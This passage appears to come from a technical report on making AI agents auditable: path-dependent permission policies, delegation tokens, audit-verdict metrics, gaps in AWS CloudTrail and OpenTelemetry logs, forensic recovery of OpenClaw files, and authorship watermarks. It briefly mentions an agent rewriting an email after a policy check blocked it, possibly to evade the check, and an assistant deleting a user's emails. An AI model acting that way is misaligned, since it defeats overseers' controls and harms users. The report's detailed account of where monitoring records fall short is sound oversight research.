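So far, an action has been either in Could or not, regardless of what the agent did before, but many real rules depend on the agent's earlier actions. For example, a company may let an agent read confidential records and email outsiders, but forbid it to email outsiders after reading those records.

Kaptein and colleagues offer a framework for rules of this kind. An execution path is the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task, P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Each step has a type, an input and an output, and it may be a model call, a tool call or a delegation to another agent. Before the agent takes a new step s*, a policy j gives a number between 0 and 1:

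πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1].

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, Pᵢ is the path up to step i, s* is the proposed action with its input, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that taking the step would violate the policy. It has to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same four inputs can reproduce the result.

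The email rule becomes a policy that returns 1 if s* is an external email and Pᵢ contains a read of confidential records, and 0 otherwise. When the agent asks to read the records, the path is empty and the policy returns 0. When it then asks to send the email, the path contains the read and the policy returns 1. If it had sent the email first, the policy would have returned 0 for both steps.

A list of allowed tools cannot express this rule. With two tools there are only four possible lists, and none produces the required result:

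| Allowed tools | Read alone | Email alone | Read, then email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Read and email | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| *What the rule requires* | *Allowed* | *Allowed* | *Blocked* |

In the framework, such a list is a special case of a policy, one that depends only on the agent and the type of action, not the path. Software that assembles agents at runtime could work around this limit by withdrawing the email tool as soon as the agent has read the records. But the software would then be applying a rule about the path and using the list only to enforce it.

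Microsoft's toolkit has this limitation too, and in April 2026 rules about sequences of calls were still on its roadmap.

The shared record Σ lets a policy also depend on what other agents have done. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. Once an advisory agent has seen data on a pending deal, the policy stops it from delegating work to a trading agent, although it could have done so before seeing the data. An investigator therefore could not tell from a perfect copy of an agent's configuration whether a step was allowed, because that may also depend on the agent's earlier steps or on what other agents had done.

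The framework has weaknesses, several of which Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. It has not been tested in experiments. Scores from several policies combine as 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), so ten policies that each return 0.1 for the same action give 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, which may be enough to block an action that no single policy would block on its own. Whether 0.65 counts as permission depends on a threshold the organisation chooses. In the version built by Kyvvu, a company with which two of the authors are affiliated, the scores so far only indicate severity and are not measured probabilities.

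A rule about the order of actions is also a crude substitute for a rule about where information can go. It would stop an agent from emailing a lunch invitation after reading a confidential record, but would miss a script that read and sent the record in one step. Zhou and Zhang survey systems that instead label data and track the labels through the agent's work, which is more precise but depends on the labels being right.

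### Whose permission counts

What an agent is permitted to do depends on people, usually several. The organisation owns the data and sets the rules. It lets a developer build an agent for a particular purpose and gives a user certain rights, and the user then asks the agent to do something. None of them can pass on more authority than they have. An agent acting on a user's behalf is therefore permitted to do at most what the organisation's rules, the agent's purpose, the user's rights and the request all allow. For example, a manager who may see salaries cannot give that right to an assistant approved only for expenses.

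An agent that runs every night without a user cannot inherit a user's rights, so the organisation has to give it authority directly. Microsoft (2026) says in its guidance on agent access that teams consistently fail to establish whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated rights or a mixture. The answer determines whose approval the agent needed.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way for a service to check that a request comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permission. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons, and uses three tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The third, the delegation token, states what the agent may do and for how long. The user signs the delegation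 token, which contains references to the other two, such as their hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data).

South and colleagues distinguish between limits on tasks ("draft a financial report") and limits on resources (which files or databases the agent may use). They want to rely mainly on structured, machine-readable rules about resources, because ordinary software can enforce them. They do not consider natural language reliable enough to be a policy on its own, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts. A model can translate a user's sentence into structured rules, which the user then reviews. They concede that the model may mistranslate and the user may not notice.

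A valid delegation token also doesn't prove that the person who signed it still had the authority to delegate the task. Moreau could have signed one on the morning of April 2, and it would have shown truthfully that she had asked the assistant to look up salaries, but not that she still had the right to do so. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this with a protocol that checks an agent's authority against the same versioned record that governs the organisation's human staff, and checks at each use that the information is still fresh.

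When an agent is assembled at runtime, the token identifies the agent, but its instructions and tools may change with the next message. The user's signature may therefore cover an identifier and not the configuration in force. Kaptein and colleagues propose that the organisation register a hash of each agent's definition, compare it at the start of every task, and register a new one after each change. If each agent exists for only one request, the organisation would have to register a hash for every request or register only the rule that assembles the agents.

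An organisation may also have to answer for actions it never authorised. South and colleagues point to the legal doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for what an outsider reasonably believed its agent was authorised to do. They also cite a case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given a customer.

A chain of permissions also does not identify the cause of the harm. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Agents* that work on authenticated delegation addresses who may act, while tracing who caused an outcome through several agents remains largely unsolved. In Moreau's case, the chain leads from the company through the application to Moreau and does not include the failed refresh.

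## What makes an agent auditable

An investigator can find out why the assistant gave Moreau a colleague's salary only if the company kept suitable evidence from that morning. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to judge afterwards whether it complied with the rules and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues distinguish auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when someone can determine whether the system complied and, if it did not, assign responsibility. Auditing is the work of reaching that judgement from the evidence, which even excellent auditors cannot do if the agents left nothing usable.

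Observability and monitoring also differ from auditability. Observability tools collect traces of model calls and tool calls so that engineers can see what a system is doing and fix it. These traces may lack approvals, the caller's identity or protection against later changes, and an audit may depend on any of these. Monitoring means watching an agent as it runs so that a person or program can step in, and it doesn't have to leave a record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a chat filter, which can delete a harmful message without logging the conversation.

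That paper was an early argument for collecting such evidence. It uses "visibility" to mean information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. It proposes identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that investigators can use after an incident. Chan and colleagues left open how much to log, partly because a detailed log of an agent's work can reveal much about its user's life.

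### The audit verdict and its five conditions

Nian and colleagues start from the result that an audit should produce and work back to the evidence it requires. A defensible audit ends in a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it occurred, and ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the supporting record. In Moreau's case, s is the lookup of Hartog's salary, and c includes the fact that the application was treating Moreau as a manager. Under a rule that only current managers may see their team's pay, ν is "violate". A useful r would point to the failed refresh, and σ is whatever prevented someone from quietly editing the log in the three weeks before Hartog complained.

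Each part depends on one condition, which the paper measures as follows.

| Part | Condition | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| s | Recoverable actions | Action coverage rate (ACR): share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity (RF): average share of the necessary fields that the record preserves for those actions |
| c | Coverage of the execution | Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC): share of phases that the record identifies. Gap burden (GB): total length of the missing phases |
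| ν | Checkable policies | Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR): share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record |
| r | Attributable responsibility | Attribution completeness (AC): share of relevant actions with a full chain back to whoever started the task |
| σ | Intact evidence | Integrity strength (IS): a level on a scale from no protection to digital signatures |

The two metrics for actions capture different failures. Let S be the set of relevant actions, F̂(a) the fields that the record preserves about action a, and F(a) the fields needed to reconstruct its external effect. Then

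ACR = |{a ∈ S : F̂(a) ≠ ∅}| / |S|,

and RF is the average of |F(a) ∩ F̂(a)| / |F(a)| over the actions that appear in the record. Suppose an agent makes four database queries, and reconstructing each one takes four fields: the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the time. A log with only the name and time of every query has ACR = 1 and RF = 0.5. It proves that the agent queried the database four times, but not what it looked up. A log with one complete entry and nothing about the other three queries has ACR = 0.25 and RF = 1.

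Phases are stretches of an execution such as a retry, an approval or a handoff to another agent. In the paper's example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was working normally or evading the check. Gap burden matters because an LPC of 0.9 may mean that the record lacks a phase of one step or one of a thousand steps.

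An execution is auditable, for a given record and set of rules, if GB stays at or below a chosen limit and the other six metrics in the table reach chosen minimums. The same log can therefore be sufficient for one set of rules but not for another. The operator has to choose these thresholds, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no empirical guidance on this. They also restrict the framework to rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It doesn't cover a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer.

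They argue that an audit needs all five conditions because each can fail while the other four appear to hold. They think the five are also enough, but have no formal proof.

### Why one missing field can prevent a verdict

An auditor who checks a rule π against the whole record L can reach one of three outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable, written ⊥. Proposition 1 in the paper gives a condition for the third. Let Fπ be the fields that π requires, and Sπ the steps whose records could supply them. If some field in Fπ is missing from the record of every step in Sπ, then π(L) = ⊥.

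The proof follows from the definition. An auditor can decide the rule only if the records of the steps in Sπ together contain every field in Fπ. None of them contains f, so the auditor cannot decide the rule. Logging more events does not help unless one of them includes f, which could be the user's role, for example.

Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost immediately from the meaning of "requires". But in practice, it means that whoever designs the log format determines which rules anyone can check later.

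To check the rule "only managers' sessions may hold the salary tool", an auditor needs to know whether the session held the tool and whether the user was a manager.

| Tool list in the record | Role: manager | Role: employee | Role missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the salary tool | Complies | Violates | Undecidable |
| Does not include it | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Missing | Complies | Undecidable | Undecidable |

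The proposition is slightly too strict for this rule. If the tool list and the role both count as required fields, it makes all five cells with a missing field undecidable, but two of them have a clear answer. A session without the salary tool cannot break the rule, whoever the user is, and neither can a manager's session. But proving a violation, which is usually what an investigator is trying to do, always requires both fields.

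An auditor needs the tool list as well as the log of tool calls, because the log shows only which tools a session used. A call to the salary tool proves that the session had access to it, but an employee's session could also have access all day, in breach of the rule, without ever calling the tool.

In practice, checking the rule takes more than two fields:

- an identifier for the invocation and the time of each model call, because the tools can change between messages;
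- the tools that the harness sent with each call, including their definitions, because a tool with a harmless name may also return salaries;
- the user's identity;
- the role that the application used, and the date of the copy it came from;
- the role in the staff directory at that moment, which the directory's own history may supply;
- the version of the rule in force.

Moreau's case shows why an auditor needs both roles. The application recorded her role as "manager", so an auditor with only that field would conclude that her session complied. Proposition 1 covers missing fields, but a wrong field can do more damage because it leads to a definite but false verdict. Protecting the record against tampering would not help, since it would preserve the wrong role. An auditor who also had the directory's history would reach the verdict "violate", and the mismatch between the two roles would suggest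 the failed refresh as the cause.

### Do the five conditions cover configuration?

Configuration seems to belong under context, but the context metrics count only phases. A phase is observed if an auditor can infer from the record that it happened and what kind it was. Suppose the log of Moreau's invocation labels three phases: assembling the agent, looking up the salary and replying. Then LPC = 3/3 = 1 and GB = 0, even if the log contains nothing about the instructions and tools that the first phase produced.

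Recoverable actions alone do not fill the gap. An auditor can reconstruct the lookup's effect from the tool, the name entered and the salary returned without knowing what else the model could have done or what its instructions were. The responsibility chain may omit both the failed refresh, which the chain of permissions also omits, and the developer who wrote the assembly rule. Integrity does not add the missing information, because it protects only what is already in the record.

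Checkable policies come closest to exposing a record that lacks tool lists. If the rule about the salary tool is in the set, such a record will leave it undecidable for some sessions, and SPDR, the share of rules that can be decided, will fall. This works only if someone has written the rule, and a company with no rules has an SPDR of 1 by convention. Even when the rule exists, a record can leave it undecidable and still pass if there are ten rules and the minimum SPDR is 0.9. The paper's definition of accountability is stricter, because it requires a verdict on every relevant rule. It still would not cover a question nobody had foreseen, such as whether a sentence in the instructions encouraged the model to discuss the pay of former team members.

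The framework allows a simple fix. The operator chooses which steps count as relevant actions, so it can include the assembly of the agent. The effect of that action is the configuration, so a high RF then requires the record to contain the configuration's six parts. Nian and colleagues raise part of this as an open problem when they ask what minimum record of origin a dynamically selected skill should carry.

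Their proposed Auditability Card, a short disclosure that developers would publish with an agent, has the same gap. It has six questions: which actions the system records, which phases it covers, which policies a machine can check, what responsibility chain is available, what protects the record, and what happens if logs are missing. A developer could answer all six well without disclosing whether anyone can recover the instructions and tools used in a particular invocation, so the card needs a seventh question about this for agents assembled at runtime.

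Other frameworks mention configuration more directly, but most attach it to something that lasts longer than an invocation. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that instances of the same system can have different tools and prompts. They proposed an "agent card", attached to an agent's identifier, that could list the agent's tools, permissions and goal, and describe how it was created. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) develops the idea of giving each instance an identifier, which could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. But if an agent's tools change between messages, a card written at the start of the conversation soon becomes misleading. The activity logs that Chan and colleagues describe contain certain inputs and outputs, so the change may not appear in them.

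In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a chronological, tamper-evident record of the events and decisions in a model's life, including who approved what. They treat prompts, search indexes, tool schemas and safety policies as versioned assets, and they want reviewers to be able to reconstruct the state of a deployed system. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank's investigators search the trail for approvals and configuration changes around the date of the complaint to establish which prompt templates and settings were active.

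This works well if a configuration stays in place until someone changes it, but not if it exists for only one request. The trail's core format has identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment but none for the invocation, although a free-form field could hold one. Ojewale and colleagues add that a trail shows the order of events but not that one caused another.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing how agents reach their results. It includes system prompts, policies and tool lists among the things to trace, and it distinguishes links that software recorded during the run, links that someone inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared. For configuration, a tool list that the harness saved is recorded evidence, a list that an investigator reconstructs from the code is inferred, and the model's own account of its tools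 is only declared. The harness can record that a sentence was in the model's input, but finding out whether the model's action depended on that sentence takes further work, such as running the agent again without it.

The survey found little reporting of protection against tampering. Wang and colleagues built their collection outwards from fifteen starting works and had no independent second coder, so this finding describes only the works they reached.

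*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) takes up the five conditions but argues that trust should rest on a certificate produced when the system decides on each action, not only on evidence assembled later. This suits short-lived agents because their configuration still exists when the certificate is produced.

### The scan of six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues argue that agents generally lack auditability, based partly on a security scan. The scanner, described by Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) in *Agent Audit*, checks an agent's Python code and configuration files for problems such as exposed passwords and tools that pass unchecked input to dangerous operations. It produced 617 findings in six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It classified 269 of them as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned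 tools that accept unvalidated input from the model.

The scanner's findings do not measure auditability, because it neither ran the agents nor examined their logs. The paper presents them as a proxy, on the grounds that projects that neglect basic security are unlikely to meet the harder demands of auditing. Some flaws do affect auditing directly, such as when agents do not authenticate one another and an auditor cannot be sure which of them sent a message. The connection is much weaker for the most common type of finding, tools that accept unchecked input, because such a tool can still log its input in full and a perfectly secure one may log nothing.

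The number is also uncertain. The scanner found 40 of the 42 known flaws in its developers' benchmark, with six false alarms. But in *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) inspected the scanner's findings for two other agents and confirmed none in one and three in the other, with many false positives. Nian and colleagues also scanned the assistant OpenClaw and got 680 findings, but automatic sorting marked 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw intentionally gives its extensions.

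They also acknowledge that the scanner and the tools behind their other evidence come from their own group. That evidence includes an experiment in which a checkpoint in front of tool calls wrote protected records with little delay. They have not yet measured all five conditions on a single deployed system.

### Recovering authorship when logs are missing

Later analysis cannot recover a field that was never recorded and left no trace elsewhere. But some evidence of responsibility may survive in what the agents wrote. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers a text that several agents produced together, whose logs and agent names have since been lost.

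The method requires giving each agent a secret key in advance. The key slightly shifts the probabilities with which the agent's model chooses the next token. These shifts did not significantly affect the models' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, but over a longer passage they form a detectable pattern. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks a change of author where the pattern changes.

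With four to six agents in three arrangements, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The best method without planted signals assigned 72.9% to 76.6% correctly. Two language models given only the text and the number of agents assigned at most about 32% correctly.

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. The researchers tested three diagnostic procedures on transcripts of failed tasks in which people had already marked the responsible agent. On clean transcripts with planted signals, the procedures named the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. After the researchers removed the agents' names, accuracy was at most 4.2% without the signals and 21.5% to 24.5% with them.

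The method works only if the agents carry the signals from the start, and heavy rewriting gradually erases them. The experiments also did not cover people who deliberately remove or forge the signals. If all the agents that an application assembles at runtime share a key, the signal identifies only the application. If each agent has its own key, the operator must keep a registry entry for every invocation, and could store the configuration there too. In Moreau's case, everyone agrees that the assistant wrote the reply with Hartog's salary in it, and a signal in the wording would not reveal which role the application had used for her.

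## What today's logs keep and what they omit

A company that runs agents usually has some logs already. Its cloud provider records calls to the provider's services, its engineers collect telemetry to find faults, and an agent running on an ordinary computer leaves files on the disk. Nobody designed these logs to preserve the configuration an agent was running with, but they may be all an investigator has after an incident.

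### Cloud audit logs

CloudTrail is AWS's log of calls to its own services. Each entry records the caller, the time, the network address and some of the request's parameters. AWS sorts the entries into management events, such as creating or changing a resource, and data events, which mostly come from using a resource. CloudTrail records management events by default, but customers have to turn on data events and pay extra for them because their volume can be very high.

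AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* sorts Bedrock's operations as follows.

| Operation | Type of event | Logged by default |
|---|---|---|
| Create or change a stored agent | Management | Yes |
| Call a stored agent (InvokeAgent) | Data | No |
| Call an inline agent (InvokeInlineAgent) | Data | No |
| Call a model directly (InvokeModel, Converse) | Management | Yes |
| Check text against a guardrail (ApplyGuardrail) | Data | No |
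| Search a knowledge base (Retrieve) | Data | No |

The default log also omits calls to stored agents, but less is lost because an investigator can still see who created or changed the agent and when, and can look up the stored version. An inline agent has no separate creation step, so the only CloudTrail entry about its configuration is the one for the call itself, which CloudTrail writes only if the customer has turned it on. A company that replaces stored agents with inline ones therefore loses the configuration record that CloudTrail keeps by default, even if nobody changes the logging settings.

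To log inline agents, a customer has to name them in CloudTrail's settings as a separate type of resource, which is easy to miss. The guide's command that is supposed to log all Bedrock data events for every type of resource leaves out inline agents, so a customer who copies it still has no record of them. The command lists only stored agents, knowledge bases, flows (predefined sequences of steps) and guardrails.

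Turning on the right CloudTrail event may not be enough, because the entries contain little of what a model reads or writes. AWS's sample entry for a direct model call omits the prompt and response, and its only request parameter is the model's identifier. The sample for a guardrail check gives the guardrail's identifier and version, the result, and whether the text was an input or an output, but not the text itself. AWS gives no sample for an inline agent, so a company should make a test call to check whether the entry includes instructions and tool lists. The entry for Moreau's request would also identify the caller as the application's AWS role, when an investigator needs to know which person was using the application.

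Two other Bedrock features can supply the missing text. Model invocation logging, which is also off by default, saves model requests and responses to storage that the customer controls. An agent trace covers the steps of one invocation, including the prompts, tool calls and results. Bedrock returns the trace to the calling application if the request enables tracing, and the application then has to save it.

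An investigator has to combine these sources because CloudTrail identifies the caller but the text is stored elsewhere. AWS warns that CloudTrail entries do not appear in any particular order. If a model streams its answer, CloudTrail adds another entry at the end with the number of tokens. This entry has the same operation name as the original call but no request parameters, so the investigator has to match the two by request identifier. The sample entry shows 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens. An investigator could tell from these figures that the input was long, but not whether it consisted of instructions, tool definitions or documents.

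Even when a customer logs guardrail checks, the entries may not show which guardrail produced which result. In AWS's sample, the request names one guardrail and an organisation enforces another. One blocked violent content and the other blocked an email address, but no field in the entry links each result to its guardrail, and AWS warns against relying on the order of the results. It recommends using the guardrail trace, where available, for these details. The sample also gives a version only for the guardrail that the request named. If the request names none and an enforced guardrail applies, the identifier and version fields both contain "ENFORCED". The investigator can identify the guardrail from the entry's list of resources, but the resource names in the sample don't include the version, which determines which rules applied.

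### Traces and spans

To find out why an agent was slow or failed, engineers usually look at its trace. A trace describes one request from beginning to end and consists of spans. A span records one operation, with its start and end times, a link to the operation that contains it, and a set of named attributes. A trace of Moreau's request would have a span for the whole invocation. That span would contain three others, for the first model call, the salary lookup, and the second model call, which produced the reply.

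OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for this kind of data. Its conventions for generative AI standardize attribute names so that software from different companies can read the same traces. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The engineer needs to know whether the model, a slow tool or a series of retries caused the delay, and a trace can show which, even if it omits the agent's instructions.

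The April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and its companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, cover the six parts of a configuration unevenly. They give each attribute a level that determines when software records it. Software always records required attributes and records conditionally required ones whenever the stated condition holds. It should normally record recommended attributes, and it records opt-in attributes only if the user turns them on.

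| Part | Recorded without opting in | Recorded only after opting in |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name of the requested model, if available; normally also the model that answered and settings such as temperature | |
| Instructions | | Full text |
| Tools | Normally the name and description of each tool the agent calls | Definitions of all available tools; arguments and results of calls |
| Guardrails | | |
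| Knowledge sources | Identifier of the source | Search query; list of retrieved documents |
| Credentials | | |

The blank cells for guardrails and credentials mean that these conventions have no attribute for them at all.

The agent's version is conditionally required, so it should appear in the trace whenever the software has it. The version may be enough for a stored agent that callers cannot override, because an auditor can use it to look up the agent's instructions and tools. But an agent assembled for one request may have no version, and in AWS's newer harness, the version may point to a configuration that the caller partly replaced. The defaults therefore work best for agents that developers define in advance.

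The default trace of Moreau's request would show that the agent called the compensation tool at 9:14 and would probably include the tool's description. It would not contain Hartog's name, because the name was an argument of the call. It would also omit the role the application had used and the tools the agent had but did not call.

OpenTelemetry gives several reasons for leaving content out by default. Instructions, messages and outputs can be sensitive, and they are often large. Storing them costs money and may conflict with regulations. An organisation may also want to give different people access to operational data and users' data, which is difficult if both are in the same trace. The only reason given for leaving out tool definitions is their size.

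These are good reasons to keep conversations out of ordinary telemetry, but weaker reasons to leave out the configuration. The template for managers in Moreau's company contained nothing about Hartog, and the tool definitions were the same for every manager. The conventions give instructions, tool definitions and messages separate attributes, so a company could record the instructions and tool definitions without the messages. It would miss some instructions, however, because OpenTelemetry puts any that are part of the chat history in the messages attribute. Instructions can also contain personal data if the harness adds a user's memory to them.

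OpenTelemetry describes two options for users who want to keep content. They can put it on the spans, which suits test systems and others with little data and few privacy constraints. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and recording a reference on the span. The second option would suit an auditor well, but the conventions do not yet define a common format for the reference and still mark that part as work to be done.

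Software can use a hook, a function that runs at a set point, to upload the content to separate storage. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that the hook should run even when the telemetry system discards the span, which matters because many systems keep only a sample of their traces and may discard the trace of an invocation that did harm. The hook receives the instructions, inputs and outputs, but the guidance does not list tool definitions among the data it receives. The hook can also change the content before anything records it, for example to remove personal data, so the stored instructions may differ from those the model received.

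### A span for guardrails

In December 2025, OpenTelemetry contributors proposed a span for guardrail checks in pull request 3233. Microsoft has implemented such a span in its telemetry software. Each check gets a span attached to the operation it protects, such as a model call or a tool call. If several guardrails check the same operation, each can have its own span, which avoids the ambiguity in CloudTrail's combined entries. The span records the guardrail's name, what it checked, its decision and optionally a reason. It can also list findings, each with a risk category, a severity and a score. Recording the checked text itself is again opt-in.

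This would be a clear improvement for an investigator, because the span would identify a refusal and the guardrail that made it. But in Microsoft's example code, the span starts with the decision "allow" and the program changes it to "deny" after the evaluation. If the program failed in between, the span could show an approval that no guardrail gave. An absent span is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that no guardrail applied, that one ran without producing telemetry, or that the system discarded the trace. An auditor could tell these apart only with a separate list of the guardrails that should have run.

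The shared standard has been slower to cover guardrails. At the end of April 2026, the contents list of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had spans for creating agents, invoking them, running workflows and executing tools, but none for guardrails. Microsoft's version records findings under its own event name, so other companies' software may not recognise them.

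The project has since moved these conventions out of its main repository, according to a notice in OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that in August the new repository still marked the conventions as in development and had no official release. A company that builds its audit records on these attributes should expect some names and levels to change, and note which version of the conventions each record follows.

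### What an agent leaves on a disk

OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails, runs on a machine that its user controls. Much of what it does leaves files there, which investigators can examine as they would files on any computer. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the contents of these files in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, which they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

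The researchers began by reading OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux, set it up and held conversations with the agent, saving an image of the whole disk after each action, including the installation. To find what each action had changed, a program compared the disk images from before and after it and listed new, missing, renamed and altered files, as well as changed timestamps. The researchers filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and compared their contents with what they had entered.

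The most useful files were the session transcripts, which contain the messages between user and agent, the name, arguments, result and time of every tool call, and any model switches during the session. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an investigator can still read it. Some transcripts contain the model's reasoning, but OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider sends, and several providers now send summaries instead of the full text. By the measures of Nian and colleagues, the transcripts are a good record of actions.

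OpenClaw keeps an agent's configuration in several places. A settings file names the model, the communication channels and the permissions. OpenClaw builds the system prompt from other files, which describe the agent's personality, safety boundaries and environment. The session index can list the skills in use and include the text about them that went into the prompt. The agent's long-term memory is mostly plain text files. A credentials file holds the keys for the model's provider.

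The researchers could not recover the finished input, which OpenClaw assembles from these files for the model and does not store. A report in the session index can list the files that went into the prompt and the names of the available tools, but it gives only the length of each tool's description and does not identify the code behind the tool. The report is also unreliable as evidence because it may be missing or may describe only the latest state of the session.

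The runtime logs partly fill this gap. In the experiments, they had entries listing the tools the model had for a particular run. The entries do not name the session, so an investigator has to match them by time, usually to a run that started just before. OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old, a limit written into its code, whenever the logging software starts or the logging settings change. An investigator who restarts OpenClaw to inspect it may therefore destroy the best evidence of which tools it had on the day of the incident.

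Backups of the settings file last longer. OpenClaw keeps earlier copies, each with the time of its last change. Gruber and Hilgert use the most recent copy from before a given moment to estimate the settings at that moment, and they call the result approximate. If the copies date from March 3 and March 20, the current file from April 5, and the incident from March 28, the investigator would use the March 20 copy. This estimate covers only the settings file, and the personality and memory files may have changed separately between March 20 and March 28.

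Investigators can recover some older versions of those files from the transcripts. A transcript shows a file's contents if the agent read it with its tools, and the change if the agent edited it that way, but not edits the user made directly. In long sessions, OpenClaw replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. The transcript marks where this happened, and after that point the model may not have been able to see everything that came before.

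The study covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the software was changing quickly. The researchers did not examine the computer's memory or network traffic, or test how long the evidence survives. OpenClaw is also in some respects a favourable case, because it runs continuously on one machine and saves its conversations. Gruber and Hilgert compare their findings with those of an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents. Investigators in that study found the system prompts in the developers' scripts but recovered no structured records of tool calls, and the conversations existed only in the computer's memory. A customer who uses an inline agent in the cloud has no disk to examine, and the session data disappear soon after the conversation ends.

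### Reconstructing permissions and replaying behaviour

An investigator who recovers an agent's configuration and runs the agent again may see it behave differently from the original run. Gruber and Hilgert held constant everything they could control and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of periodic tasks, which left different traces. Files that ordinary code produces, such as settings and credentials, were the same in every run.

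They identify three causes of variation between runs: the model chooses its output partly at random, the input differs slightly because memory and other files change, and outside services give different answers at different times. Better records would remove much of the variation from the last two, since an investigator could supply the original input and tool results. The randomness in the model would remain. Traces that follow OpenTelemetry's conventions may include the temperature and the seed, a number that starts the random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry, reusing the seed only makes the same result more likely.

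This limits what anyone can learn from a replay. Suppose a model makes a particular tool call 30% of the time on a given input. An investigator who repeats the run three times has a 0.7³ ≈ 34% chance of never seeing the call, even though the agent originally made it. Seeing the call in a replay also does not prove that the original agent made it. With many repetitions, the investigator can estimate how likely the call was, but they still need the original record to learn whether it happened.

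Reconstructing what the agent was permitted to do does not require the model to behave the same way twice. If the software saved the list of tools the harness sent to the model, the credentials that applied, and the policy versions in force, the investigator can read them without running anything. In Moreau's case, a saved tool list and the role it was based on would show that the application treated her as a manager, whether or not the model would look up Hartog's salary again.

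The two tasks become harder to separate when a model assembles the agent, as in AWS Labs' framework, because the same randomness then affects which tools the agent has.

Replays are still useful for finding causes. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes a method called DoVer that changes a suspect message, instruction or plan and reruns everything after it to see whether the outcome changes. Another method keeps the earlier steps unchanged, so that differences before the change do not affect the result. Replays give stronger evidence about a cause than a transcript alone, but they require a system that investigators can safely run again. Some actions, such as sending an email or a payment, are irreversible and cannot simply be repeated.

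### How much published logging methods cover

The same survey (not the one on evidence tracing by Wang, Zhang and colleagues) covers 90 studies of agent logs published between 2024 and August 2026. It compares logging methods by where they observe the agent, how they collect the data and what they save. One of its criteria is permission information, which includes granted permissions, access scopes and limits on authorisation. An agent's identity alone does not count, because it does not show whether an action was allowed.

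Wang and colleagues find that logging methods commonly save inputs, outputs, timing and other operational data, but save permissions and reasoning less consistently. They attribute the difference to how easy each type of data is to observe. Software can detect a tool call as it happens, but someone has to deliberately expose the permission and connect it to the call. A few methods do this. One places a gateway between agents and outside services and links each action to the authority that an earlier agent delegated. Another records the sending and receiving agents along with access information.

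The survey's criteria cover prompts, results and permissions, but none specifically requires a record of the definitions of all the tools a model received. A method could save every prompt and tool call and do well on the criterion for inputs and results, even if an investigator could not tell which other tools had been available. The framework of Nian and colleagues has a similar omission.

Many methods record in detail what happens inside each agent, but fewer preserve the connection when one agent passes work to another or to an outside service. Most methods collect data from inside the agent's own software, where the context is available, but they may miss some of what reaches other systems. Collecting data from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system, captures more of what reaches those systems but less about why. Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine the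 two. Both would help for an agent assembled at runtime. The harness can save the tool list it sent, and a gateway can record which calls reached the payroll database.

The survey covers published research, mostly from major conferences and journals. It excludes industry documentation and papers that only introduce a tool, so it does not measure what companies log in practice. Some companies may keep far better records than the literature suggests, and others may keep only default logs.

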